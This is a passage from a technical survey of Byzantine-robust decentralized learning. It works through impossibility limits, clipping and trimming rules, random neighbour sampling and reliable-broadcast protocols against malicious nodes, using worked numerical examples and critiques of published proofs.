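He and colleagues don't test their proof against a known membership list, but the proof fails if nodes have such a list and sign their messages. Suppose every node has a list of all participants and their public keys, signs its number, and forwards the signed numbers it receives. The honest nodes form a connected network, so every honest number eventually reaches everyone. The Byzantine node can't sign for B's nodes, and its imaginary nodes aren't on the list, so it can contribute only one number of its own. If it signs two different ones, honest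 nodes can compare them and discard both. With ten nodes per group and numbers between 0 and 1, the Byzantine node can shift the average by at most 1/21, or about 0.05.

Neither signatures nor the node list is enough alone. The attacker can create a key for each imaginary node if there is no list. Without signatures, it can misreport what B's nodes hold, so A receives conflicting reports about B, one across the bridge and one from the Byzantine node, and can't tell which is false. This fits the connectivity condition given earlier for separate links. To tolerate one Byzantine node, a network must stay connected after any two nodes are removed, and here removing two nodes can separate A from B.

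He et al. give two reasons for not assuming such a system. Authenticating every node's messages with signatures is very inefficient because communication grows with the square of the number of nodes. It also requires every node to have a unique identifier that all the others know, which they consider impossible on general networks. They treat *Sybil attacks*, in which one attacker creates many fake nodes, as a separate problem whose decentralized solutions sometimes need complex infrastructure such as blockchains.

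Forwarding everyone's signed model means the dumbbell's bridge carries ten models each way per round, compared with one in gossip. Still, "impossible" seems too strong, because a company that owns all the sensors in a network can install a list of keys before training starts. Such a list is much harder to maintain when strangers can join and leave at will, as they could in the Covenant-72B run. Theorem II is best read as a limit for networks in which nodes know only their neighbours.

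### A limit in terms of µ2 and b

Gaucher and colleagues prove a limit that holds even if every node knows the layout of the network. They first define progress. Let x̄ be the honest average before any communication, x_i the model of honest node i at that point, and x_i⁺ its model afterwards. A method makes progress on a network if there is some r below 1 such that, for all starting models,

Σ_i ‖x_i⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ r Σ_i ‖x_i − x̄‖²

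where both sums run over the honest nodes. Agreement alone isn't enough, since the nodes must also get closer to the average they started with.

Their Theorem 3.5 concerns all networks whose honest part has an algebraic connectivity of at least µ2 and in which no honest node has a Byzantine weight above b. No method can guarantee progress on every such network unless

2b < µ2

The proof uses three groups of m nodes. Nodes within a group are all linked to each other, and each node also has k links to each of the other two groups. One group is Byzantine, but the honest nodes don't know which.

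Suppose group 1 holds x, group 2 reports x, and group 3 reports y. If group 3 is Byzantine, all honest nodes already agree on x, so the initial error is zero and the progress condition forces them to stay at x. Group 1 can't rule this out, so it must stay at x whenever it receives these messages. By the same argument, it must also stay at x if group 2 reports y and group 3 reports x.

Now let groups 1 and 2 be honest and hold x and y, respectively. The Byzantine group 3 reports x to group 1 and y to group 2. Each honest group sees one other group that agrees with it and one that doesn't, so neither moves, and no progress is possible.

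With links of weight 1, each honest node has a Byzantine weight of b = k. The value of µ2 comes from the pattern with +1 in one honest group and −1 in the other. Each of the mk links between the groups adds 4 to the numerator of the formula for µ2, and the denominator is 2m, so µ2 = 4mk/(2m) = 2k. Gaucher and colleagues check that no other pattern gives less. So 2b equals µ2. With m = k = 1, this is the earlier three-node network, where a Byzantine node kept two honest nodes apart by agreeing with each of them.

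Adding honest neighbours within a node's own group doesn't help. With m = 1,000 and k = 1, each honest node has 1,000 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, yet no method can guarantee progress. However, a third of all nodes in this network are Byzantine.

Unlike the proof of Theorem II, this one depends on equivocation. If honest nodes had signatures and a membership list, group 2 could forward what group 3 had signed, and group 1 would see the contradiction.

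In a fully connected network, the condition 2b < µ2 reduces to the familiar one-third bound. If every link has weight ω, µ2 is ω times the number of honest nodes and b is ω times the number of Byzantine nodes, so the condition requires more than twice as many honest nodes as Byzantine ones.

Gaucher and colleagues also show that the limit can't be tightened in these terms, because a clipping rule given the identities of the Byzantine neighbours would make progress whenever 2b < µ2. Their practical rule works without this information but needs 4b < µ2.

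### Two networks with twenty honest nodes

If 20 honest nodes are all linked to one another with weight 1, µ2 is 20. The theorem then does not rule out b up to 9, so each honest node could have nine Byzantine neighbours. With ten, a third of the 30 nodes would be Byzantine.

If the same 20 nodes form two groups of ten with one link between them, assigning +1 to one group and −1 to the other shows that µ2 is at most 4/20 = 0.2 (the exact value is 0.169). A single Byzantine link of weight 1 gives 2b = 2, which is more than ten times the limit.

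Giving the bridge more weight doesn't solve this. A pattern with 0 at both ends of the bridge, +1 at the other nodes of one group and −1 at the other nodes of the second group gives an upper bound on µ2. The bridge contributes nothing to the numerator, and the 18 links between the zeros and the other nodes contribute 1 each. The denominator is also 18, so µ2 is at most 1 whatever the bridge's weight, but tolerating one Byzantine link requires µ2 to exceed 2.

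Gaucher and colleagues caution that a method doesn't necessarily fail on a given network when 2b ≥ µ2. The theorem shows only that no guarantee based on b and µ2 alone can cover that case, and other properties of a particular network may let a method tolerate more Byzantine neighbours.

A ring of 100 nodes, an example not taken from the paper, shows how large the difference can be. Each node has links of weight 1 to the two nearest nodes on either side, and one node is Byzantine. Here b is 1 and µ2 is below 0.02, so 2b is over 100 times too large. But cutting this ring in two requires removing four nodes, which is more than exact agreement requires with one Byzantine node. If the nodes know the layout and forward every model along several routes, they can all end up with the same 100 models, at most one of them bad. A robust average of those models would be close to the honest average. This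 takes far more communication than gossip.

### Adding links

He and colleagues recommend adding random links to a poorly connected network. In their dumbbell experiment, adding a second link sped up plain gossip and ClippedGossip, but on its own it didn't help the three filters.

One extra link would also do little to strengthen a guarantee against attackers. The next table applies the condition 2b < µ2 to two groups of ten nodes, with every link at weight 1 and the links between the groups spread evenly over the nodes.

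| Links between the groups | µ2 | Byzantine neighbours per honest node that the theorem leaves room for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 (fully connected) | 20 | 9 |

Allowing even one Byzantine neighbour takes at least 11 links between the groups.

New links can also lead to Byzantine nodes. If a share q of all nodes is Byzantine and each node has d random links of weight 1, about qd of its links lead to Byzantine nodes. When d is large, b is close to qd and µ2 is close to (1 − q)d, so the condition 2b < µ2 becomes roughly 2q < 1 − q, or q < 1/3. So random links can remove a bottleneck, but they can't raise the tolerable share of Byzantine nodes above a third.

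### Pulling models from random nodes

Nodes can also choose new neighbours every round. In *Epidemic Learning* (2023), each node sends its model to s randomly chosen nodes. A Byzantine node can exploit this by ignoring the limit and sending a model to every honest node in every round. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* proposes RPEL, in which each honest node instead requests models from s randomly chosen nodes and combines them with its own using a robust aggregation rule. A Byzantine node can then influence only the nodes that request its model.

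Choosing neighbors at random removes the permanent bottleneck. Suppose ten honest nodes hold 0, ten hold 100, and nobody attacks. If the two groups form a dumbbell whose bridge has a weight of 1/11, one round of gossip narrows the gap between their averages from 100 to about 98. If every node instead averages its own number with those of six random others, the gap falls to about 10.

A dissensus attacker therefore can't concentrate on a few critical links, and the spectral attack has no lasting division of the network to exploit. The attacker also gains nothing by choosing its position in advance. On a fixed network, a defense must allow for all the Byzantine nodes surrounding one victim, whereas RPEL's analysis covers attackers that take over different nodes in every round.

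Byzantine nodes can still equivocate, because they can answer each request with a different model, or even send a node its own model back. But they can't be sure of reaching the same node in the next round, and any difference they create soon mixes with models from across the network.

### How many models to pull

The number of Byzantine nodes in a random sample varies. With ten Byzantine nodes out of 100 and s = 15, a node draws 1.5 of them on average. In simulations of 200 rounds, however, the most that any honest node draws in a single round is seven. Counting the node's own model, that is 7 out of 16 models, or 44%. RPEL's designers call this the *effective adversarial fraction*, and the aggregation rule has to tolerate it even though only 10% of the network is Byzantine.

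Fortunately, the required sample grows slowly with the network, roughly with the logarithm of its size. In a simulation with 100,000 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine, 30 pulls per round were enough to preserve an honest majority at every node for 200 rounds. A binomial calculation for the same network gives the expected number of times that an honest node loses its majority during the run:

| Models pulled per round | Expected number of lost majorities |
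|---|---|
| 10 | 2,600 |
| 20 | 13 |
| 30 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.0004 |

At 30 pulls, at least one node would still lose its honest majority at some point in about one run in 15, although one captured node for one round may do little harm. The paper's general formula is much more conservative and gives 683 pulls for 99% certainty in this network.

Training with a server has the same problem when only a few machines take part in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a setting where 15% of all machines were Byzantine, a safe share overall, and each machine had a 2% chance of taking part in a round. In more than 21% of rounds, the participating machines did not meet the conditions for robustness. The final error was higher, and training had sudden setbacks late in the run.

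### Tests of random pulling

In the RPEL experiments, nodes trained image classifiers under several attacks that could send each victim a different message. Each node replaced every model with an average of the models nearest to it, then applied a trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, with three Byzantine nodes out of 20, pulling six models per round gave close to 75% accuracy, about as good as contacting every other node.

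Another experiment compared RPEL with ClippedGossip, CS+ and a trimming rule running on fixed random networks that carried the same number of messages. Under ALIE and dissensus, RPEL was more robust, especially when each node had few neighbours, and its worst-performing node did consistently better. The comparison somewhat favours RPEL, because dissensus was designed for fixed networks and the random networks may not have met the other methods' connectivity requirements. It didn't include the spectral attack.

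The theory doesn't cover all of these runs. It guarantees convergence if κ + 1/ĥ is below 1/6, where κ measures the aggregation rule's worst error and ĥ is the number of honest models each node can count on, including its own. That requires at least seven honest models. In the photograph runs with six pulls, a node could count on only four, so the theory doesn't guarantee the good accuracy observed there.

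RPEL also assumes that any node can contact any other equally easily, which rules out sensors that can reach only nearby devices. It assumes too that all nodes work in synchronized rounds. Without synchronized rounds, Byzantine nodes could stall training by answering requests late.

### Keeping the choice random

A node must know all the others to choose neighbours uniformly among them. Large networks often use a *peer-sampling* protocol instead, in which nodes exchange lists of contacts and pick neighbours from them. Byzantine nodes can flood these lists with their own identifiers. *GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) points out that Byzantine nodes can then make up a far larger share of a node's neighbours than of the network, or even cut the node off from all honest ones.

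Older protocols limit this flooding. According to *AUPE* (2026), the Brahms protocol rebuilds each node's contacts from the identifiers other nodes push to it, those it pulls from their lists, and a random sample of identifiers it has already seen. It also limits pushes and blocks an update when it detects an attack. Belal and colleagues argue that such protections suit the spreading of messages better than training. A message only has to arrive eventually, but in training, one round with too many Byzantine neighbours can let in a bad model that then spreads. The more recent Basalt protocol controls the Byzantine share of a node's neighbours only on average over many rounds, so the share often exceeds what the aggregation rule can handle.

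In GRANITE, each node keeps a growing record of every identifier it has encountered and chooses neighbours from that record, so an attacker gains less and less by repeating the same identifiers. The node also estimates how many of its current neighbours may be Byzantine and sets its filter accordingly. Belal and colleagues report that training still converged with up to 30% Byzantine nodes, on networks up to nine times sparser than the theory behind the aggregation rules requires. The record would offer little protection if an attacker could keep inventing new identifiers, because each one would look like another node worth contacting.

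## Defence by limiting how far a neighbour can pull

An honest node can't identify its Byzantine neighbours, but it can use its own model as a reference because that model came from honest training. In one family of defences, node i takes the differences x_j − x_i between the models it receives and its own, limits them, and moves its model by the weighted sum of the limited differences. Most of these rules still let a distant neighbour pull the model a little, whereas UBAR and BALANCE, which also use the node's own model as the reference, accept or reject each neighbour's model whole.

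### ClippedGossip

He and colleagues first called their rule self-centered clipping. *Clipping* shortens a vector to a maximum length τ and keeps its direction:

clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖)

Node i clips every difference to its *clipping radius* τ_i and then averages as usual:

x_i ← x_i + Σ_j w_ij clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i)

Whatever the Byzantine neighbours send, together they can move node i by at most b_i τ_i, but the rule also reduces the pull of honest neighbours that are far away. The rule becomes plain gossip when the radius τ_i is infinite, and node i trains alone when it is zero.

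He and colleagues choose the radius by balancing the two kinds of error. Let

S_i = Σ_k w_ik ‖x_k − x_i‖², summed over the honest neighbours k of node i

Clipping an honest difference of length d removes d − τ, which is less than d²/τ, so the total loss from honest neighbours is at most S_i/τ. The attackers contribute at most b_i τ. The sum of the two is smallest when

τ_i = √(S_i / b_i)

and the squared error in node i's step, compared with honest gossip, is then at most 4 b_i S_i.

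The node from the earlier example holds 0 and has honest neighbours at 3 and 6 and one Byzantine neighbour, with all weights at 1/4. Here S_i is 11.25 and the radius is √45, about 6.7. Both honest models pass in full, and the attacker can shift the node by at most 1.7. The node ends between 0.57 and 3.93, compared with 2.25 under honest gossip.

### Theorem I and its extremes

Let D be the consensus distance before a round, x̄ the honest average at that point, x̄⁺ the honest average afterwards, and b the largest Byzantine weight at any honest node. Theorem I of He and colleagues gives two bounds for ClippedGossip with a suitable radius:

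(1/n) Σ_i ‖x_i⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ (1 − γ + c√b)² D

‖x̄⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ c² b D

The first bounds how far the nodes end up from the old average, and the second bounds how far the average moves in one round.

If the honest nodes already agree, D and S_i are both zero, so the radius is zero, no message has any effect, and the nodes stay in agreement. If no node is Byzantine, the first bound becomes (1 − γ)² D, the ordinary rate for gossip. On a fully connected network, γ is 1 and the theorem matches a known guarantee for robust aggregation with a server. On a badly connected network, where γ is below c√b, the term in brackets exceeds 1 and the theorem does not guarantee progress.

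The proof gives c = √32, so it guarantees progress only if b is below γ²/32, which is about 3% on a fully connected network. In their discussion, He and colleagues write that ClippedGossip provably ensures robustness with, for example, γ = 0.35 and 10% attackers. With c = √32, a gap of 0.35 allows only 0.4% attackers, and the example would need c to be about 1.1. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, so the method may well work with 10% attackers in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

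For training, the method adds *momentum*: each node steps along a running average of its recent gradients, which smooths out the random noise that attacks such as ALIE hide in. If b is at most of order γ², the squared gradient norm at the honest nodes' average model, averaged over the run, falls to order bζ²/γ², where ζ² measures how much the nodes' data differ. This remaining error is zero if there are no attackers or if all nodes have the same kind of data. The consensus distance falls in proportion to 1/T over T rounds.

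### A radius that nodes can compute

The formula for τ_i sums over a node's honest neighbours, and not knowing who they are is the whole problem. In practice He and colleagues suggest an adaptive rule. Node i sorts the models by their distance from its own and keeps the nearest ones, up to a total weight of 1 − b. The radius is

τ_i = √(Σ_j w_ij ‖x_j − x_i‖²), summed over the models it kept

If the node in the example counts its own weight towards the total and the attacker sends −5.9, the radius is 3.3 and the node moves to 0.75.

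He et al. describe this adaptive radius as generally a bit smaller than the theoretical one. But its formula omits the division by b, so for similar distances it is √b times the theoretical radius. That is half the theoretical radius at b = 1/4 and a tenth at b = 1/100, which would considerably slow agreement among honest nodes.

No theorem covers the adaptive rule, so the evidence for it is experimental. He and colleagues trained on a dumbbell network with five honest nodes and one Byzantine node in each group, and tried fixed radii from 0.1 to 10. Accuracy hardly depended on the radius, and the adaptive rule did well throughout. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, by contrast, calls the threshold a very sensitive parameter. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because none of the attacks it used (flipped labels, flipped bits and ALIE) is designed specifically to keep the nodes apart.

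Their other experiments mostly don't test the adaptive rule either. The averaging test with 0 and 200 used the theoretical radius, which real nodes couldn't compute, and the digit runs used a fixed radius of 1 by default. Gaucher and colleagues point out that no fixed radius can have the kind of guarantee they prove, because even after the honest nodes agree, the attackers can still push each of them by bτ in every round.

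### The robust gossip scheme

Gaucher and colleagues separate the gossip step from the method of limiting the differences. In their scheme, node i updates its model by

x_i ← x_i + η F

where η is the step size and F is any robust substitute for the weighted sum of the differences. They call F robust with factor ρ if its squared error, measured against the sum over honest neighbours only, is never more than ρ b S_i. Plain summation has no finite ρ, since one message can make the error as large as the attacker likes.

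For a step size of at most 1/µmax, any such F guarantees

(1/n) Σ_i ‖x_i⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ (1 − η(µ2 − 2ρb)) D

‖x̄⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ 2ρbη D

The term µ2 is the progress from honest gossip, and 2ρb is the most the attack can undo, so the nodes make progress when 2ρb is below µ2.

Two practical rules fit the scheme. The first is the trimming rule that the spectral attack broke. It drops the largest differences, up to a total weight of b, and sums the rest, with ρ = 4. On a fully connected network with equal weights, it is *nearest-neighbour averaging* (NNA), an existing method in which a node averages the models closest to its own.

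The other rule, CS+, clips to a radius equal to the largest τ for which the neighbours at distance τ or more have a total weight of at least 2b. With equal weights and an allowance for one Byzantine neighbour, this radius is the second-largest distance. CS+ has ρ = 2, so its condition is 4b < µ2. Reaching the limit of 2b < µ2 requires ρ = 1, which Gaucher and colleagues achieve only with a radius based on the true list of honest neighbours. It is an open question whether a rule that nodes can run in practice could also achieve ρ = 1.

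The next table applies the published conditions to 100 honest nodes, all linked to one another and to every Byzantine node with equal weights. For iterative outlier scissors, Wu, Chen and Ling's rule, it uses the condition that Gaucher and colleagues report.

| Rule | Condition | Most Byzantine nodes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 2b < µ2 | 49 |
| CS+ | 4b < µ2 | 24 |
| Dropping | 8b < µ2 | 12 |
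| ClippedGossip, original proof | b < γ²/32 | 3 |
| Iterative outlier scissors | 8b√n ≤ µ2 | 1 |

These differences are in the proofs, and the rules themselves may differ less. Gaucher and colleagues show that ClippedGossip with its theoretical radius has ρ = 4, which raises its figure from 3 to 12 without changing the algorithm.

A Byzantine neighbour can also stay silent, and a node that waits for every message would then wait forever. The scheme lets a node proceed without messages from neighbours of total weight b, but this doubles ρ. For CS+ the condition becomes 8b < µ2, so on a fully connected network the share of Byzantine nodes it can tolerate falls from just under a fifth to just under a ninth.

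### Dropping against clipping

Both rules need an upper bound on the Byzantine weight, here 1/4. For the node at 0 with honest neighbours at 3 and 6, the attacker's message leads to these results:

| Attacker sends | Plain gossip | Dropping | CS+ | ClippedGossip, theoretical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −22.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| −5.9 | 0.775 | −0.725 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
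| 100 | 27.25 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

Dropping gives the honest result of 2.25 against the two crude messages, whereas both clipping rules let the attacker pull the node. Against −5.9, dropping is the only rule that moves the node away from its honest neighbours, because it counts the attacker's message in full and discards the honest 6. CS+ shortens the 6 to 5.9, which cancels the −5.9 exactly, and the honest 3 still moves the node to 0.75.

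Under CS+, no message can push the node below 0.75 or above 3.75, so the error is at most 1.5. Dropping allows an error of almost 3. An attacker that can tune its messages can therefore do more damage against dropping, though dropping works better against faulty machines that send garbage.

Clipping is less helpful at a bottleneck than one might expect. Suppose a node on the bridge of a dumbbell holds 0, as do its nine neighbours in its own group, while its neighbour across the bridge holds 100. If the node allows for one Byzantine neighbour, CS+ sets the clipping radius to the second-largest distance, which is 0, and so blocks the bridge as completely as a median would. The adaptive radius of ClippedGossip is also 0. A fixed radius of 1 lets the node move by 1/11 per round, compared with 9.1 under plain gossip, but the movement never stops. He and colleagues used that fixed radius on the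 dumbbell with digits, which probably helps to explain why ClippedGossip kept up with plain gossip there. The guarantee for CS+ doesn't cover such a network, because µ2 is too small.

### The models agree, but the average drifts

With clipping, an attacker can still pull every honest node a little in the same direction. Suppose six honest nodes are linked to one another, three holding 0 and three holding 10, and one Byzantine node is linked to all of them. Every link has weight 1/12, so each honest node gives its own model a weight of 1/2. The nodes use CS+, and its condition holds because 4b is 1/3 and µ2 is 1/2. The Byzantine node sends 1,000 to every honest node in every round.

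| Round | Nodes that began at 0 | Nodes that began at 10 | Consensus distance | Honest average | Average squared distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 8.33 | 6.25 | 5.83 | 6.94 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.56 | 6.25 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 7.08 | 0.39 | 6.46 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 6.88 | 0.10 | 6.56 | 2.54 |
| In the limit | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 2.78 |

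The radius shrinks with the disagreement, so each push is half as large as the one before. But every push is upwards, and nothing reverses them because no node has a record that the average used to be 5. From the fourth round on, the drift does more harm than the extra agreement does good.

Gaucher and colleagues bound this for any number of rounds. Let q = 2ρb/µ2, the share of the tolerance that the attacker uses up, and let γ = µ2/µmax. With a step size of 1/µmax, the consensus distance after t rounds is at most (1 − γ(1 − q))^t times its initial value D_0, so it goes to zero. The squared drift of the average stays below

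4q / (γ(1 − q)²) · D_0

On a sparse network, the bound permits a large shift in the average. With q = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the nodes are sure to end in agreement, but the average can move by up to about 3.5 times the typical honest node's initial distance from it. The nodes might then have done better not to communicate, at least if the aim was only to find the average. The bound covers the worst case, and the simple attacker in the table does far less damage.

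The drift continues during training because each gradient step creates new disagreement, which widens the radius again. When the data are heterogeneous, no method can get below an error of order bζ², even with a server. Gaucher and colleagues prove a better result for nodes that gossip several times between gradient steps, roughly 1/(γ(1 − q)) times. The part of the error due to heterogeneous data is then of order qζ²/(γ(1 − q)), which disappears when there is no attacker. The extra gossip requires more communication between nodes.

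### Removing models before clipping the rest

Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, combine the two approaches. A node removes the models most distant from its own, up to a total weight of b, and clips the rest. They set the clipping radius with ClippedGossip's theoretical formula, but replace the honest neighbours with the surviving ones, so a node can compute it without knowing which neighbours are honest.

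In the running example, this gives the same result as dropping. The node removes the 6, gets a radius of 6.6, clips nothing, and moves to −0.725. The node never clips a surviving neighbour whose weight is b or more, because that neighbour's own term in the sum makes the radius at least as large as its distance. With equal weights, clipping can therefore change the result only if the node allows for two or more Byzantine neighbours.

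The guarantee is also weaker per round. The squared error in a node's step can be up to 10b times the squared distance to its farthest honest neighbour, whereas the bound for ClippedGossip uses a weighted sum of the squared distances to all honest neighbours. In the example, the first bound is 90 and the ClippedGossip bound is 11.25. Over a whole training run, however, the leftover error is of the same order for both, bζ²/γ².

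The experimental results look much better than the bound. Yang and Ghaderi used 30 nodes, linked each pair with probability 0.5, and sorted the images of handwritten digits so that each node had only one or two of the ten digits. Under the dissensus attack, a six-layer network trained with their method was 13 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ClippedGossip when five nodes were Byzantine, and 35 points more accurate when ten were. Their method also performed best under inner product manipulation and ALIE.

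These margins probably overstate dropping's advantage. The attacks used fixed formulas and weren't tuned to barely get past the removal step, which is the kind of attack that hurts dropping most. Yang and Ghaderi also don't state which clipping radius they gave ClippedGossip, and they describe its theoretical radius as infeasible. For nodes that don't know b, they suggest starting with a low estimate and raising it until accuracy is satisfactory, which would be hard during an attack that harms only some nodes.

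### Clipping seen from the links

*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* gives a different explanation of why clipping works. It treats averaging as an optimization problem in which every node has its own model and linked nodes must end up with equal ones. The standard way to handle such constraints is to attach an extra variable, a Lagrange multiplier, to each link. Solving for these variables is the *dual* problem. Its gradient at a link is the difference between the models at the two ends, so gradient steps on the dual problem are gossip steps. ClippedGossip with one common radius is therefore gradient descent on the links instead of the nodes, with clipped gradients.

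The honest average can drift even without an attacker if each node sets its own clipping radius. When both ends of a link clip to the same radius, one honest node gains exactly what the other loses, so the average stays fixed. For example, four honest nodes holding 0, 1, 2 and 9, all linked with weight 1/4, have an average of 3. A common radius of 2 keeps it at 3. Under CS+ with an allowance for one Byzantine neighbour, it falls to 1.875 in one round. Dropping with the same weights and allowance shifts it less, to 2.06.

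A common radius also has drawbacks. The nodes must coordinate to choose it while attackers are present. The rule in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* sets the radius to zero once further agreement would cause too much drift. This ensures that the total error never rises, but the nodes may then never agree. For example, if one honest node holds 1, all other honest nodes hold 0, and the attackers control more links than that node has honest neighbours, the rule can clip all of that node's honest links to zero. For large models on a fully connected network, the analysis guarantees that the total error never rises if there are more than 4N³ honest nodes, where N is the number of Byzantine neighbours per node. With three Byzantine neighbours per node, this would require more than 108 honest nodes.

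With separate radii, each node clips twice as many neighbours as it has Byzantine neighbours, much as in CS+. The honest models then converge to one another if 4b ≤ γµ2. This condition is stricter than 4b < µ2 on a sparse network and nearly the same on a fully connected one. Dropping instead of clipping needs a margin four times as large. The guarantees in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) cover only averaging, not training.

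### Does ClippedGossip handle equivocation?

In their analysis of ClippedGossip, He and colleagues explicitly allow a Byzantine node to send a different message along each link. Their bounds hold whether or not the messages match, because each node compares what it receives only with its own model. Li and colleagues, who designed DFL-C, nonetheless write that ClippedGossip's consistency mechanism "does not handle Byzantine equivocation".

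Consider the five nodes from earlier, four honest ones at 0, 0, 10 and 10 and a Byzantine one linked to all of them, with every weight at 1/5. The median, the geometric median and Krum all left the gap at 10 when the Byzantine node sent each node its own value. Dropping fares about as badly if the Byzantine node sends −9.9 to the low pair and 19.9 to the high pair, which move only to 0.02 and 9.98. Under CS+, the worst it can do to the gap is to send extreme values in opposite directions, say −1,000 to the low pair and 1,000 to the high pair. They still move to 2 and 8, and the gap keeps shrinking by 40% per round. (This network is exactly at the edge of the guarantee, with 4b equal to µ2.)

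Equivocation therefore does not defeat clipping, but the criticism is right by the standard of DFL-C, which aims to give all honest nodes an identical model after every round. ClippedGossip brings models close together over many rounds, and an equivocator can slow this down and leave them different at any given moment. Clipping also limits only how far a message can move a model, so a backdoored model close enough to the victim's own would pass unchanged.

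ClippedGossip does not prevent or detect equivocation. The low pair receives no information about what the Byzantine node sent to the high pair, so no node has evidence against it. The Byzantine node can therefore equivocate again in the next round with the same weight.

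## Defence by making every node receive the same message

Nodes can wait to use a model until enough of them have confirmed that they received the same one. *Reliable broadcast*, which Locher and Shoup (2024) trace to Bracha's 1987 work, does this for one sender at a time. Either all honest nodes eventually accept the same message from the sender, or none accepts any. The protocol does not need synchronized rounds or signatures, but receivers must know which node sent each message, and messages between honest nodes must eventually arrive.

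### Value, echo and ready

The protocol assumes n fully connected nodes, of which at most f are Byzantine, with n at least 3f + 1. In the value phase, the sender sends its model to every node. In the echo phase, each node forwards the first model it received from the sender to all the others. Once a node has enough echoes of the same model, it enters the ready phase and sends every node a ready message for that model. It accepts the model when it has 2f + 1 ready messages for it, counting its own.

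*Order Fairness Evaluation of DAG-based ledgers* (2025) gives the number of echoes needed as ⌊(n + f)/2⌋ + 1. When n = 3f + 1, this equals n − f, the figure Li and colleagues use. A node with too few echoes also sends a ready message if it receives f + 1 ready messages, because at least one of those must come from an honest node.

The echo phase prevents honest nodes from accepting two different versions. Any two groups of n − f nodes share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members. If n is at least 3f + 1, they share at least f + 1 nodes, so at least one shared node is honest. An honest node echoes only one version, so two versions can't both collect n − f echoes. With ten nodes and f = 3, any two groups of seven share at least four nodes. With three nodes and f = 1, two groups of two may share only the Byzantine node, so the argument fails.

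The ready phase ensures that either all honest nodes eventually accept a model or none do. If one honest node accepts, it has received 2f + 1 ready messages. At least f + 1 of these came from honest nodes, which sent the same message to everyone, so every honest node eventually receives f + 1 ready messages and sends its own. Since there are at least 2f + 1 honest nodes, they all eventually receive enough ready messages to accept.

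For training, each message also needs a round number, or nodes could mistake models from different rounds for conflicting versions. *Atomic Read/Write Memory in Signature-free Byzantine Asynchronous Message-passing Systems* (2016) adds sequence numbers to Bracha's protocol in this way.

### One sender, two versions

Suppose there are three honest nodes, A, C and D, and a Byzantine sender, B. B sends model m to A and C, and model m′ to D. With n = 4 and f = 1, a node needs three echoes or two ready messages to send a ready message of its own, and three ready messages to accept. A and C echo m, while D echoes m′. The outcome then depends on what B does next:

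| B's next step | Echoes of m | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 2 | Nobody accepts |
| Echoes m′ to everyone | 2 | Nobody accepts |
| Echoes m to everyone | 3 | A, C and D all accept m |
| Echoes m to A only | 3 at A, 2 at C and D | A sends a ready message, but nobody accepts |
| Echoes m to A only, then sends C a ready message for m | 3 at A, 2 at C and D | C joins A, then D joins both, and all three accept m |

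No honest node accepts m′, because m′ can collect at most two echoes, from D and B. But B can get every honest node to accept m, even D, which received m′ from B.

The proof sketch for DFL-C, the system that Li and colleagues built on reliable broadcast, does not account for this possibility. They argue that if a node sends out several versions of its update, no version gets enough echoes, so the broadcast stays incomplete and the other nodes exclude the update. The third row of the table is a counterexample. In general, with n = 3f + 1, the f Byzantine nodes can get any version accepted by adding their echoes to it, provided it went to f + 1 honest nodes. If each of the 2f + 1 honest nodes receives one of two versions, one version always reaches f + 1 of them. The argument holds only if the attacker splits the honest nodes more finely, for example by sending one version to three of seven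 honest nodes and two other versions to two each.

The sketch's main conclusion still holds, since all honest nodes accept the same version, but an equivocator may keep its place in the round. If every recipient in Li and colleagues' equivocation experiment got a different version, no version could collect enough echoes, so the experiment probably tested only the case that the sketch covers.

Their summary of reliable broadcast has a related gap. In it, a node accepts a model as soon as it has received n − f echoes and sent its ready message. Under that rule, A alone would accept m in the fourth row. The protocol prevents this by making each node wait for 2f + 1 ready messages before accepting.

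### Agreeing on a set of updates

Reliable broadcast doesn't ensure that all honest nodes combine the same models, because each node must proceed after receiving n − f broadcasts in case the rest never arrive. Suppose four honest nodes hold 0, 0, 10 and 10, and a Byzantine node broadcasts 0 to everyone. A node that proceeds with 0, 0, 0 and 10 computes a median of 0, while one that proceeds with 0, 0, 10 and 10 computes a median of 5.

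A *common subset* protocol solves this. Every node reliably broadcasts its update, and the nodes then vote yes or no on including each broadcast. All honest nodes finish with the same set, which contains at least n − f updates. DFL-C adapts the version in *FIN* (Duan, Wang and Zhang, 2023), which takes a constant expected number of steps regardless of the number of nodes.

In each round of DFL-C, all honest nodes start from the same model θ, train it on their own data, and propose the resulting changes δ_i. After agreeing on a set, each node computes

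θ ← θ + Σ_i S_i δ_i, summed over the updates in the set

where S_i is a trust score for node i. If all honest nodes use the same updates and the same scores, they get identical models, which leaves nothing for a dissensus attack to work on.

Byzantine updates are always a minority of the set, because f/(n − f) is below one half. With ten nodes, at most three of the seven updates in the set are Byzantine, but then the set contains only four of the seven honest updates. If the three honest nodes left out are slow and have unusual data, the shared model learns nothing from that data in that round.

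### Trust scores and the penalty for equivocation

The trust score combines two measures of an update. C_i is close to 1 if the update lies near its n − f − 2 closest counterparts, much as in Krum. T_i is close to 1 if the node's updates changed little from one recent round to the next. With the settings that Li and colleagues used, the score becomes

S_i ← 0.8 S_i + 0.2 q_i / Σ_k q_k, with q_i = √(C_i T_i)

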